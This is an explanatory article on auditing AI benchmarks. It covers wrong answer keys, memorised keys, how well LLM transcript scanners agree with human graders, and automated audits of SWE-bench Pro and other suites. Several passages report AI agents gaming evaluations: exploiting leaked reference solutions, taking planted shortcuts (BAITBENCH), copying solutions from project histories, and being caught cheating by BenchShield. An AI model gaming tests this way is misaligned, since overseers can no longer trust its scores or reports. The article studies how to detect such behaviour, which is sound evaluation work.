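One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. GPT-5 gave a general condition that includes more pairs, such as (9, 2), which works because 9² + 2² = 85, 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, and 17 divides 85. One counterexample is enough to show that the key is wrong, even if every other model agrees with it. GPT-5 mini, one of the judging models, had marked GPT-5's answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct.

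Reviewers often can't prove that an answer key is wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents, starting with the questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. In about 95 cases, the system disagreed with the key but the reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong. They documented these cases and left the key unchanged, which is a sensible default because models often make the same mistakes.

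### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Some benchmark makers keep only questions that current models fail. This raises the share of wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 190 they don't solve and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

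The filter doesn't make a unanimous vote against the key more trustworthy, because questions with traps also pass the filter. In the Bayes example, all 354 disputed questions would pass, and the key would still be wrong in 46% of them.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a filter of this kind. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe a review of the whole set in two stages:

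1. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked explanation. Several models tried each problem eight times, and in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged.
2. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections. Models proposed others, and in-house experts made the final choice. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

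The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the question depended on an unstated assumption. Repeated failure by strong models could trigger another expert review, but Zhai and colleagues did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

In one method of generating text, a small model drafts the text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. One corrected question was about how often words are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The answer key had a rate below 100%, because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. The original author apparently had real hardware in mind, so the question may have been unclear as well as wrongly keyed.

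On the questions with a revised problem or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 47%. These gains are consistent with many of the original keys being wrong, but they aren't independent proof, because the models that proposed repairs could see earlier model answers. This may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. The experts evidently didn't just copy the models, since GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 still miss about half of the revised questions.

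### Agents that agree on work the grader rejects

An agent's answer is a file, a database or a program, so checking whether agents agree takes more work. Two correct versions of totals.csv can differ in row order, rounding or month labels. Maintainers therefore need a looser comparison than the grader uses. For code, they can run every agent's program on the same new inputs and compare the results.

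Suppose four agents built on different models all fail the expenses task with the same twelve totals, to the penny. They won't match that closely by luck, so either the reference solution is wrong or the agents all made the same mistake, such as leaving out refunds. The length of the matching output doesn't make a shared mistake any less likely.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined rejected work in ELT-Bench, where agents build data pipelines. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must load data from several sources into a warehouse and turn it into specified tables. The grader compares each column with an expected one. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, got 46 of the 203 tables right (22.66%). Across 81 tasks, it produced tables with a total of 660 mismatched columns.

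Zanoli and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, try to defend the key. For each column, it tested different readings of the instruction until it found a database query that reproduced the expected values exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns. A data engineer then checked every report and decided who was at fault:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
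| The grader rejected equivalent values | 156 | 23.6% |
| The description was ambiguous | 32 | 4.8% |
| No reasonable reading gives the expected values | 30 | 4.5% |

In one column, the agent gave growth rates as decimals, such as 0.0441, while the key had percentages, such as 4.41, so all 178 of the agent's values were exactly 100 times smaller than the key's. In another, "most influential user" in the key meant anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, though other users had scores above 87,000.

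Of the 81 tasks, 67 had at least one benchmark fault, but 55 of those also contained a real mistake by the agent, which is why the repairs raised the score only to 66 tables (32.51%). Most of the gain came from a less strict grader. In a blind check of 20 columns that only the new grader accepted, a majority of three engineers judged each one equivalent to the answer key.

The 30 columns with wrong keys were harder to repair. Three engineers who had seen neither the key nor the model's proposed correction each wrote their own queries. On average, two engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns. At least two agreed on 24 of the columns, and their answer matched the model's in 41.7% of those. Because the right answers remained uncertain, Zanoli and colleagues removed all 30 columns.

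After the repairs, a second agent with a different scaffold improved from 41 tables to 66. The first agent also reached 66, but not on the same tables. This confirms that the repairs help more than one scaffold. It is weak evidence about the answer keys, because both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could share its mistakes.

### Models that have learned the wrong key

Models can agree with one another and still be wrong. They can also agree with a wrong answer key because it was in their training data, as SWE-bench Verified's solutions were for some models. The question then looks sound because no model's answer differs from the key.

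One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problem statements of a 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 gave the expected answer. Ballon and colleagues see this as a sign that the benchmark may have leaked into training data. The key may well be right here, but a model could repeat a wrong one from memory just as easily.

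In the Bayes example, suppose each model has a 30% chance of having memorised the key to any given question, independently of the others. All five can then disagree with the key on only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the questions. The number of wrong keys exposed by unanimous dissent falls from 164 to 28, and the number of traps falls from 190 to 32. Precision stays at 46%, so the reviewers notice nothing unusual, but they find only a sixth as many wrong keys.

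Maintainers can test for memorised answers by changing the details of a question. For example, if they give the agents a new list of expenses, an agent that memorised the old totals may repeat them instead of working out new ones.

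## How often do transcript scanners agree with human graders?

The best way to test a scanner is to compare its verdicts with those of people who read the same transcripts. In its 2025 study of 6,390 transcripts, the UK AI Security Institute assumed its scanners' results were accurate without validating them, and listed validation among the improvements to make. Mohl and colleagues published a direct comparison of scanners with human graders in July 2026.

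### Design of the study

They wrote one scanner prompt for each of four faults: access to the answer, failing tools, answers that are easy to guess, and ambiguous answer formats. They ran each prompt on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scanners and human graders used the same severity scale from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or 3 (a clear fault) counted as a flag.

Five people did 770 reviews of development transcripts, which the researchers used to improve the prompts. Real faults were rare in these transcripts, so the researchers also created artificial ones, for example by pasting the reference solution into the agent's instructions. They then froze the scanners and tested them on other transcripts, from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, CVE-Bench, the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics chips.

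Because a random sample of test transcripts would have contained few faults, the team aimed to review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't for each benchmark. This overrepresented flagged transcripts, so the team then weighted the results by the total number of transcripts in each group.

Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 100. Reviewers check 25 from each group, and find faults in ten of the flagged transcripts and one of the others. Each flagged transcript they read stands for four (100/25), and each unflagged one stands for 36 (900/25):

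| | In the sample | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 10 | 40 |
| Faulty but not flagged | 1 | 36 |
| Recall | 91% | 53% |

In the real study, reweighting lowered GPT-5.4's estimated recall for ambiguous answer formats from 70% to 25%. Reviewers found 20 transcripts with this problem, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, but the six it missed represented many transcripts that nobody reviewed.

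### Weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Gema and colleagues used for MMLU, compares agreement with what chance would produce. The ordinary version counts every disagreement equally. On a scale from 0 to 3, that would make a 0 against a 1 as bad as a 0 against a 3. Mohl and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa, which squares the difference between the two grades, so that a gap of three counts nine times as much as a gap of one:

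weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if the grades were paired at random)

Here are invented grades for ten transcripts:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Scanner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, an average of 1.2. Pairing every human grade with every scanner grade gives an average squared difference of 2.58, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.2/2.58 = 0.53. If the scanner had given the last transcript a 3, kappa would be 0.90, even with the three small disagreements.

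### Results by fault type

The table gives the reweighted results on the test set. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

| Fault | Faulty transcripts in sample | Scanner | Recall | Precision | F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess | 19 | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 62% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 69% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
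| Access to the answer | 62 | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| | | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Ambiguous format | 20 | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| | | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Tool failure | 10 | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| | | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The scanners were best at detecting guessing, possibly because the instruction often shows how many plausible answers there are. They were worst at detecting tool failures, where Sonnet 4.6 could barely tell faulty transcripts from sound ones.

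GPT-5.4 had a high kappa but a low F1 on answer formats, probably because people usually gave unclear cases a 1, while scanners often scored them higher. The difference between a 1 and a 2 hardly affects weighted kappa, but it determines whether a transcript is flagged, so F1 is more relevant for triage.

All of these figures are rough. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 faulty transcripts for each type of fault, but even the enriched sample contained far fewer. The tool-failure results are based on only ten faulty transcripts. GPT-5.4 missed one of them, and the 95% interval for its recall runs from 42% to 100%.

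### Combining the two scanners

The two models often disagreed, so the researchers tried two ways of combining their results. One flags a transcript if either model does. The other averages the two grades and rounds down, so it flags a transcript only if both grades are at least 2, or if one is 3 and the other is 1.

| Fault | Either scanner: recall | Either scanner: precision | Average: recall | Average: precision |
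|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess | 93% | 58% | 52% | 79% |
| Access to the answer | 75% | 37% | 39% | 64% |
| Ambiguous format | 61% | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| Tool failure | 78% | 15% | 10% | 17% |

Accepting a flag from either scanner helped most with ambiguous formats. Recall rose to 61%, from 45% for the better scanner, while precision stayed about the same. The two models evidently caught mostly different transcripts. For the other three faults, adding Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 raised recall by at most five points and lowered precision by a few points.

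Averaging gave the highest precision for every fault but greatly reduced recall. For access to the answer, it did much better during development, where it raised precision from about 50% to 79% and still caught 47% of the faults. On the test set, its precision was only two points higher than Sonnet 4.6's.

The combinations beat both single scanners on F1 only for ambiguous formats (0.40 against 0.37), though Mohl and colleagues write that this happens often. The better reason to use two models is that maintainers can choose between missing fewer faults and reading fewer false alarms.

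### Why most tool-failure flags were wrong

GPT-5.4's precision on tool failures was 16%, so about five of every six flags were false alarms. Its specificity, the share of transcripts without tool failures that it left unflagged, was 89%. Precision was low despite the high specificity because tool failures were rare.

If a share f of the transcripts is faulty, then

precision = recall × f / (recall × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f))

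Solving for f gives

f / (1 − f) = precision × (1 − specificity) / (recall × (1 − precision)) = (0.16 × 0.11) / (0.74 × 0.84) = 0.028

So only about 3% of the transcripts had a tool failure. In 1,000 transcripts, that looks like this:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 107 | 128 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 865 | 872 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The scanner wrongly flags only 11% of the sound transcripts, but most transcripts are sound, so it produces 107 false alarms and 21 correct flags. It is still useful for triage, because reviewers could read the 128 flagged transcripts instead of all 1,000 and find three quarters of the faults.

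By the same calculation, about 20% of the transcripts in the guessing test were faulty. GPT-5.4's specificity there was slightly lower, at 86%, but its precision was 62%. If tool failures had been as common, the tool-failure scanner's precision would have been about 63%. The rarity of tool failures therefore explains nearly all of the gap in precision between GPT-5.4's best and worst results. It doesn't explain Sonnet 4.6's poor performance, because the model flagged 17% of the transcripts with tool failures and 8% of those without.

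A detector that raises many false alarms can still look precise on a benchmark where many tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues had models check 50 airline tasks from TAU-bench, 25 of which manual review had found faulty. GPT-5 had 66% precision and 92% recall, but it flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 6% if only 3% of the tasks were faulty.

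Recall can mislead too. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in scripted customer-service runs and compared each faulty run with its original. One judge, a small open model, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the faults didn't change the reply, so the judge couldn't have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the fault, and it flagged the fault-free originals just as often.

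The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of 100 sound ones. But 100 sound runs are too few to estimate its precision reliably when faults are rare. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, so if 5% of runs were faulty, precision could be from 55% to 100%.

### How many clean transcripts are enough

Maintainers may also want to know when they can stop looking. If a share f of transcripts is faulty and a grader catches a share r of the faults, the chance that n transcripts reveal none is (1 − f × r)ⁿ. To rule out a fault rate of f with 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less, so

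n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f × r)

For a 5% fault rate and people who catch 80% of faults, this gives 74, which Mohl and colleagues round to 75. For a scanner that catches half, n is ln(0.05)/ln(0.975), or about 120. Lower fault rates take many more transcripts:

| Share of faults caught | To rule out 5% | To rule out 3% | To rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 124 | 373 |
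| 50% | 119 | 199 | 598 |

The researchers chose 50% recall as a cautious assumption for scanners, but several of their own scanners did worse. Ruling out a 5% fault rate would take 239 transcripts at GPT-5.4's recall of 25% on ambiguous formats.

The calculation also assumes that people check every flag and dismiss the false alarms. Without that check, a scanner that wrongly flags 11% of sound transcripts would flag about 13 of 120 even if the benchmark were perfect. The calculation also treats transcripts as independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. If a task requires a month format that it doesn't state, all ten of its runs have the same fault, so 120 runs of 12 tasks provide much less information about a benchmark than one run each of 120 tasks.

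### Sources of error

Some false alarms came from missing context, as with the packages that CORE-Bench leaves out on purpose. Others came from an unfamiliar format, such as the conversations between the agent and a simulated customer in τ²-bench, which had no equivalent in the development transcripts. In one run, the customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 graded this 3, apparently because it mixed up the two speakers and took the answer for leaked information. Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader both gave it a 0.

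The prompts caused some of the disagreement. The guessing prompt covered both how many answers were plausible and whether the agent guessed, and Mohl and colleagues saw the scanners mix up the two. They recommend narrower scanners. The prompt for detecting access to the answer deliberately included an instruction to flag doubtful cases, because people could dismiss them later.

The tool-failure prompt was also stricter than the human rubric. The rubric assigns a 1 to rare failures that may not have affected the result, but the prompt assigns a 2 for even a single tool error. The prompt contradicts itself by listing "permission denied" as a sign that a tool is working normally and then counting permission errors as failures. Some of the disagreement with human graders may therefore come from the different rules, which a better model wouldn't fix.

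Scanners also often miss faults because the transcript doesn't contain the evidence. When the researchers gave agents the reference solution, many ignored it and did the work honestly, sometimes failing the task. Every run had the leak, but few transcripts showed it clearly. Mohl and colleagues suggest running agents that deliberately look for shortcuts, so that the transcripts contain evidence the scanners can detect.

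Another remedy is to give the scanner more than the transcript. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) recorded events in the surrounding system, such as what the agent submitted and what the grader read. They report 96% accuracy in detecting whether an agent had cheated, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only transcripts. This difference may overstate the benefit, since 36% is worse than random guessing and a better transcript scanner would probably narrow the gap. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) can open the agent's files and run its code, and must support each finding with checkable evidence, such as a line number in a log.

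### How far to trust the human grades

The comparison treats the human grades as correct, but Mohl and colleagues report that the graders often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a fault. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed, though agreeing on a grade didn't make those cases less ambiguous.

The graders saw the scanners' output on the test set, which may also have raised their agreement with it. GPT-5.4's weighted kappa rose from 0.19 on the development set to 0.74 on the test set for ambiguous formats, and from 0.41 to 0.75 for guessing. Agreement normally falls on new data, because researchers tune their prompts to the development set. But the two sets contained different benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's kappa for access to the answer fell from 0.50 to 0.40, so it isn't clear how much seeing the output affected the graders.

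*RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, avoided this problem by having people label 100 runs in two stages. They first judged each run without seeing the automatic labels, and the software locked their answers. It then showed them the automatic labels with the reasons, and they agreed with 84% of one kind of label and 89% of the other. The locked answers are the main measure of accuracy, and the later ones show how many automatic labels people accept after reading the reasons.

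Some faults, such as refusals, are much easier to agree on than others. Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 labelled samples, and it reached an F1 of 0.998 with Claude Sonnet 4. A refusal is usually clear from the agent's words, while whether something counts as a tool failure depends on what the benchmark's author intended.

### Scanners built on newer models

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are no longer the best models available. Several studies since July have tested newer ones, but mostly on finding agents' mistakes and cheating rather than broken tasks.

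Luo and colleagues report the best result. Two of them independently labelled 39 successful runs, and the team's pipeline of judging models gave the same label on all 31 runs where the two agreed exactly. This comparison leaves out the other eight runs, which people found hard to label. The two agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 87% of runs, but kappa was only 0.25. Two people will often agree by chance when most runs get the same label, and a kappa of 0.25 implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement.

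*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of agents in business software, found the same pattern as Mohl and colleagues. Models labelled each step of the agents' work as supported by the evidence or not, and two reviewers then judged 60 steps of each kind without seeing the labels. Both reviewers agreed with all 60 "supported" labels, but one agreed with only 32 of the 60 "unsupported" labels and the other with only 30. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reviewers' final decisions in 92 of the 120 cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 96. Many "supported" labels could still be wrong. By the calculation above, 60 cases without an error rule out an error rate of 5% but not 4%, which would be about 700 of the study's 18,106 "supported" labels.

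Agreement between judging models is a poor substitute for checking their labels against human ones. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take planted shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of runs (kappa 0.87). But on 25 cases, most of them chosen for their difficulty, each matched the human label only 19 times. In *Transect*, a tool for reading long transcripts, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) also warn that agreement doesn't establish that a label is right, and they leave the final judgment to the reviewer.

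Newer models can also be stricter without being more accurate. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had models look for the mistake in coding runs. Judges based on GPT-6 reported no mistake in only one of 47 failed runs, compared with 11 for GPT-5.5 and 13 for the older o3. But the GPT-6 judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed, but a scanner that flags most successful runs saves reviewers little reading.

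Judging models vary so much in strictness that a threshold that suits one may not suit another. *Incident-Arena* (2026) compared four judging models on 2,272 runs of agents repairing computer systems. OpenAI's Astra called far more runs suspicious than the others did, but the judges agreed more on how the runs ranked by suspicion than on which category each belonged in. Maintainers can therefore have people review runs in order, starting with the most suspicious, instead of relying on a fixed grade as the cut-off.

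## Do automated audits of whole tasks match human audits?

An audit checks a whole task, while a scanner checks a transcript for one kind of fault. In the two fairest comparisons of automated and human audits, a single model found 54% to 67% of the faults that people had found, and five models together found 83%. On a third benchmark, engineers found about a quarter more broken tasks than AI investigators did, mainly because the engineers noticed more tests that were too lenient.

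### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, the company published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit went like this:

1. An automated filter read each task's instruction and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
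2. Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each flagged task several times. They could run the tests, study failed attempts and search the project's code, which often fills a gap in the instruction. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
3. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

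OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The faults fell into four main types: tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out requirements, instructions that mislead, and tests that cover too little. In 74% of cases, the engineers' labels overlapped with the agents'. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agents did.

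The largest difference was in tests that cover too little. This was the engineers' most common label for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agents gave it to 30 (4.1%). Excluding those tasks, the two reviews found similar numbers of faulty tasks, 180 for the engineers and 170 for the agents. The agents likely found fewer lenient tests partly because such tests leave no failed attempts to investigate.

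OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If this refers to the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, the engineers agreed that all 200 were broken and identified 49 more, so the agents found 80% of the broken tasks in the flagged set. But the engineers had four labels for types of fault and only one for a sound task, so "not broken" could easily fail to be the most common label even when they disagreed about whether a task was broken.

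The agreement may also be too high because the engineers could read the pipeline's analysis after forming a first judgment but before assigning a label. Comparing the agents with those first judgments would have been a cleaner test.

A bigger gap is that OpenAI describes no human review of the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the filter's recall is unknown. If people would judge 5% of those tasks broken, the filter caught 92% of all broken tasks. If they would judge 15% broken, it caught 79%.

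### What turned up among unflagged tasks

The repair of SWE-bench Pro by Dan and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how much work automated audits leave for people. Their two audits flagged 200 tasks, which is coincidentally the same number that OpenAI's agents judged broken. Twenty-three engineers then checked every flag, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. For each claim, they cited the file and line that supported their verdict.

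The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. On 142 tasks, they either edited the instruction because of a flag or set the task aside, so the flags' precision was between 71% and 78%. Of the rejected flags, 26 were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution, which makes this the least reliable kind of flag.

Finally, the team reviewed the whole benchmark and edited 323 of the 531 tasks that neither audit had flagged. Most of these edits changed only the grading files, for example to stop a script from running unrelated tests. But in at least 77 of these tasks, the instruction left out something the hidden tests required, such as an exact string or the order of the results, and the team had to add it. (The paper counts 94 such additions, of which at most 17 could have been to flagged tasks.) If those 77 tasks count as broken, the two audits found at most two thirds of the broken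 tasks.

This estimate is rough. An earlier automated audit had flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised before the later audits began. Dan and colleagues also required the instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks. OpenAI's investigators could accept an omission if the surrounding code made the answer clear, so some of the 77 tasks would probably have passed their review.

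Other omissions clearly mattered. Every agent setup had failed 18 of the 27 tasks in one group before their instructions were repaired. All the frontier systems now solve 15.

### One benchmark, many counts

Wang and colleagues also audited all 731 tasks, from the files alone. Counts for this one benchmark now range from 12% to 66%:

| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it counts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
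| Auto Benchmark Audit, files only | Major faults | 85 | 12% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, files only | Major or minor faults | 227 | 31% |
| OpenAI's investigator agents | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| First automated audit in the repair | Flags | 387 | 53% |
| The finished repair | Tasks repaired or dropped | 480 | 66% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. The 480 tasks include 223 where only the grading files changed, and many of those already graded most solutions correctly. But definitions probably don't explain why Auto Benchmark Audit found so few major faults. Even if all 85 tasks it rated major are among the 249 that the engineers judged broken, they make up only about a third of that group.

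Critics had warned about SWE-bench Pro earlier. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE Bench Pro is even worse*, urged developers not to switch to it because its tests left some stated requirements unchecked. A commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or their tests expected particular class names. The upper estimate is close to the results of OpenAI's two reviews, which are 23% and 25% if tasks with low-coverage tests are excluded.

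Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Leaked solutions aren't among OpenAI's four main types of fault, so its 30% figure may not include them.

#### How many tests are too lenient?

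Lenient tests are the hardest fault to count. In their repair, Dan and colleagues classified 34 tasks (4.7%) as having lenient tests, close to the 4.1% from OpenAI's agents and half the share that OpenAI's engineers found. One of those tasks is to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

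*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports a far higher number. Its method runs the existing tests on deliberately altered programs and writes new tests to catch the ones that pass. It strengthened the tests for 64.7% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The share of broken tasks may be lower, because almost any set of tests could be stricter, and the missing check may concern a case that no agent gets wrong. But the paper also found that about one in five SWE-bench patches that had passed was wrong. Nearly half of the wrong patches had faulty logic, and 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones.

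Both people and models are evidently poor at finding such gaps by reading a test and thinking about what it omits. A more direct method is to try to write a wrong solution that passes the test.

### Maintainers' fixes to Terminal-Bench 2

To measure recall fairly, someone has to find the faults without seeing the audit's results. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 did this when they proposed fixes to 22 of its 89 tasks. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, these tasks had already received an average of three hours of human review each.

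Wang and colleagues extracted 21 separate faults from the proposed changes. Four of the 22 tasks contributed none because the maintainers had only made changes such as adding memory or repairing the reference solution. Auto Benchmark Audit, using Claude Opus 4.6 and recorded runs, matched 14 faults (67%) exactly. It matched 17 (81%) including partial matches, where the audit found the same problem but described it differently or didn't file a formal finding.

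Sorting the 21 faults by the part of the task they affect shows where the tool did well:

| Part at fault | Faults | Exact match | Partial match | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Grader | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The audit matched nine of the ten instruction faults but only five of the other 11. These numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a model can find a missing requirement by comparing the instruction with the tests, while many grader and environment faults depend on what happens when software runs.

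The four missed faults were:

- A test insisted that the agent build a program with one tool, though another works equally well.
- Installation files left in the container made cheating possible.
- The instruction didn't forbid changing a database, but the grader rejected any change to it.
- The grader loaded the agent's model with software that can't open some of the models that the same library produces.

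One of the 14 exact matches shouldn't count towards recall. It concerns tests that download data from GitHub while they run, and Wang and colleagues note in their list that the maintainers' changes don't address this. Without it, the tool matched 13 of 20 faults, or 65%.

These figures also apply only to audits that used recorded runs. The survey of 168 benchmarks used files alone. On Terminal-Bench 2, a files-only audit found major faults in five tasks and minor faults in 19.

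Results on SWE-bench Verified also suggest that file audits miss a lot. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 tasks with serious faults. In a 500-task set that appears to be SWE-bench Verified, the file audit found major faults in 21 tasks and minor ones in 36, so it can have flagged at most 70% of OpenAI's 82 tasks and rated at most 26% of them as having major faults. Wang and colleagues note that their tool, without access to OpenAI's post, flagged the pylint and sympy tasks that OpenAI used as examples, but those two faults were clear enough for OpenAI to choose them as illustrations.

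### Checking the findings by hand

The maintainers' fixes are less useful for measuring precision, because they don't cover every fault in the benchmark. On the tasks the maintainers had fixed, 58% of the tool's findings exactly matched a fix. The other findings may include real faults the maintainers hadn't noticed.

Wang and colleagues therefore had people check findings directly:

| Sample | Findings | Right | Right or partly right |
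|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults, files only, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults, files only, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults, with runs, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |
| Findings on seven other Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, with runs | 11 | 73% | 82% |

The last row covers tasks that the maintainers' fixes didn't change. Eight of the 11 faults that the tool reported in these tasks were real.

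Precision was 73% for the file audits and 92% for the audits with recorded runs, but the runs may not explain the difference. The two samples come from different benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified may have clearer faults. The samples are also small, with 95% intervals of about 60% to 83% for the file audits and 75% to 98% for the audits with runs.

These reviewers started from the tool's findings and explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Their checks also can't reveal anything the tool missed.

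### BenchGuard and the BixBench experts

Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on the 50 BixBench tasks that experts had reviewed for Phylo. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, and Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate problems. The experts worked without BenchGuard's findings, so this is a fair test of recall, though several members of the BenchGuard team are affiliated with Phylo.

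Together, five models working from the files alone exactly matched 20 of the 24 problems (83%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 (54%). The models evidently found different problems, since only 11 had an exact match from three or more models.

A language model judged whether each finding matched an expert's revision. With the same findings, three different judges counted 20, 19 and 17 exact matches for the five models. Tu and colleagues checked the matches behind the highest count by hand and found none that were wrong.

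Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 problems, slightly more than BenchGuard did with the same model. Tu and colleagues also tried a version of BenchGuard in which a coding agent explores the benchmark's files. It matched 14 problems in Claude Code and 20 in Codex, which is as many as the five models matched together. But Claude Code did better than Codex on ScienceAgentBench, so neither seems to be the better auditor in general.

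#### Sorting 383 findings

The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, or almost eight per task, including many duplicates. Tu and colleagues report that 68% of Opus 4.6's findings at least partly matched an expert's revision. That figure covers only the 17 tasks that the experts had revised, and a maintainer doesn't know in advance which tasks those are. Over all 50 tasks, 21 of Opus 4.6's 66 findings matched, or 32%. For the five models together, 111 of the 383 findings matched, or 29%.

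Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 findings:

| Kind of finding | Findings |
|---|---|
| Complaint about grading, with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the agent already gets | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect scores | 44 |
| Strong sign of a real fault | 24 |

The last group covers five distinct problems that the experts' revisions don't include. One is the reference program that silently drops two samples. In another, the grader removes a minus sign from the answer. In a third, the question is about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to describe a zebra finch. Nobody outside the team has confirmed these problems, but they look like faults, so a simple comparison with the experts somewhat understates BenchGuard's precision.

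Sorting the findings took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each, because every finding cites its evidence and most were easy to dismiss. People who hadn't built the tool would probably need longer.

### When the tool writes its own yardstick

BenchGuard's results on ScienceAgentBench look even better, but the 12 known faults there are ones that BenchGuard itself had found and the benchmark's authors had then confirmed. Opus 4.6 exactly matched 10 of the 12, and the five models together matched 11.

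Suppose a benchmark has 30 faults and a tool finds 12 of them, a recall of 40%. If those 12 confirmed faults then become the list of known faults, running the tool again will give a recall close to 100%, because the 18 faults it missed aren't on the list.

The authors confirmed the 12 faults, which is good evidence that they are real, so the problem affects recall and not the findings. Tu and colleagues make the same point, calling the list "not an independent recall oracle". Auto Benchmark Audit also matched 10 of the 12, which is a fairer test because a different tool had made the list. However, both tools used Opus 4.6 and may miss the same faults.

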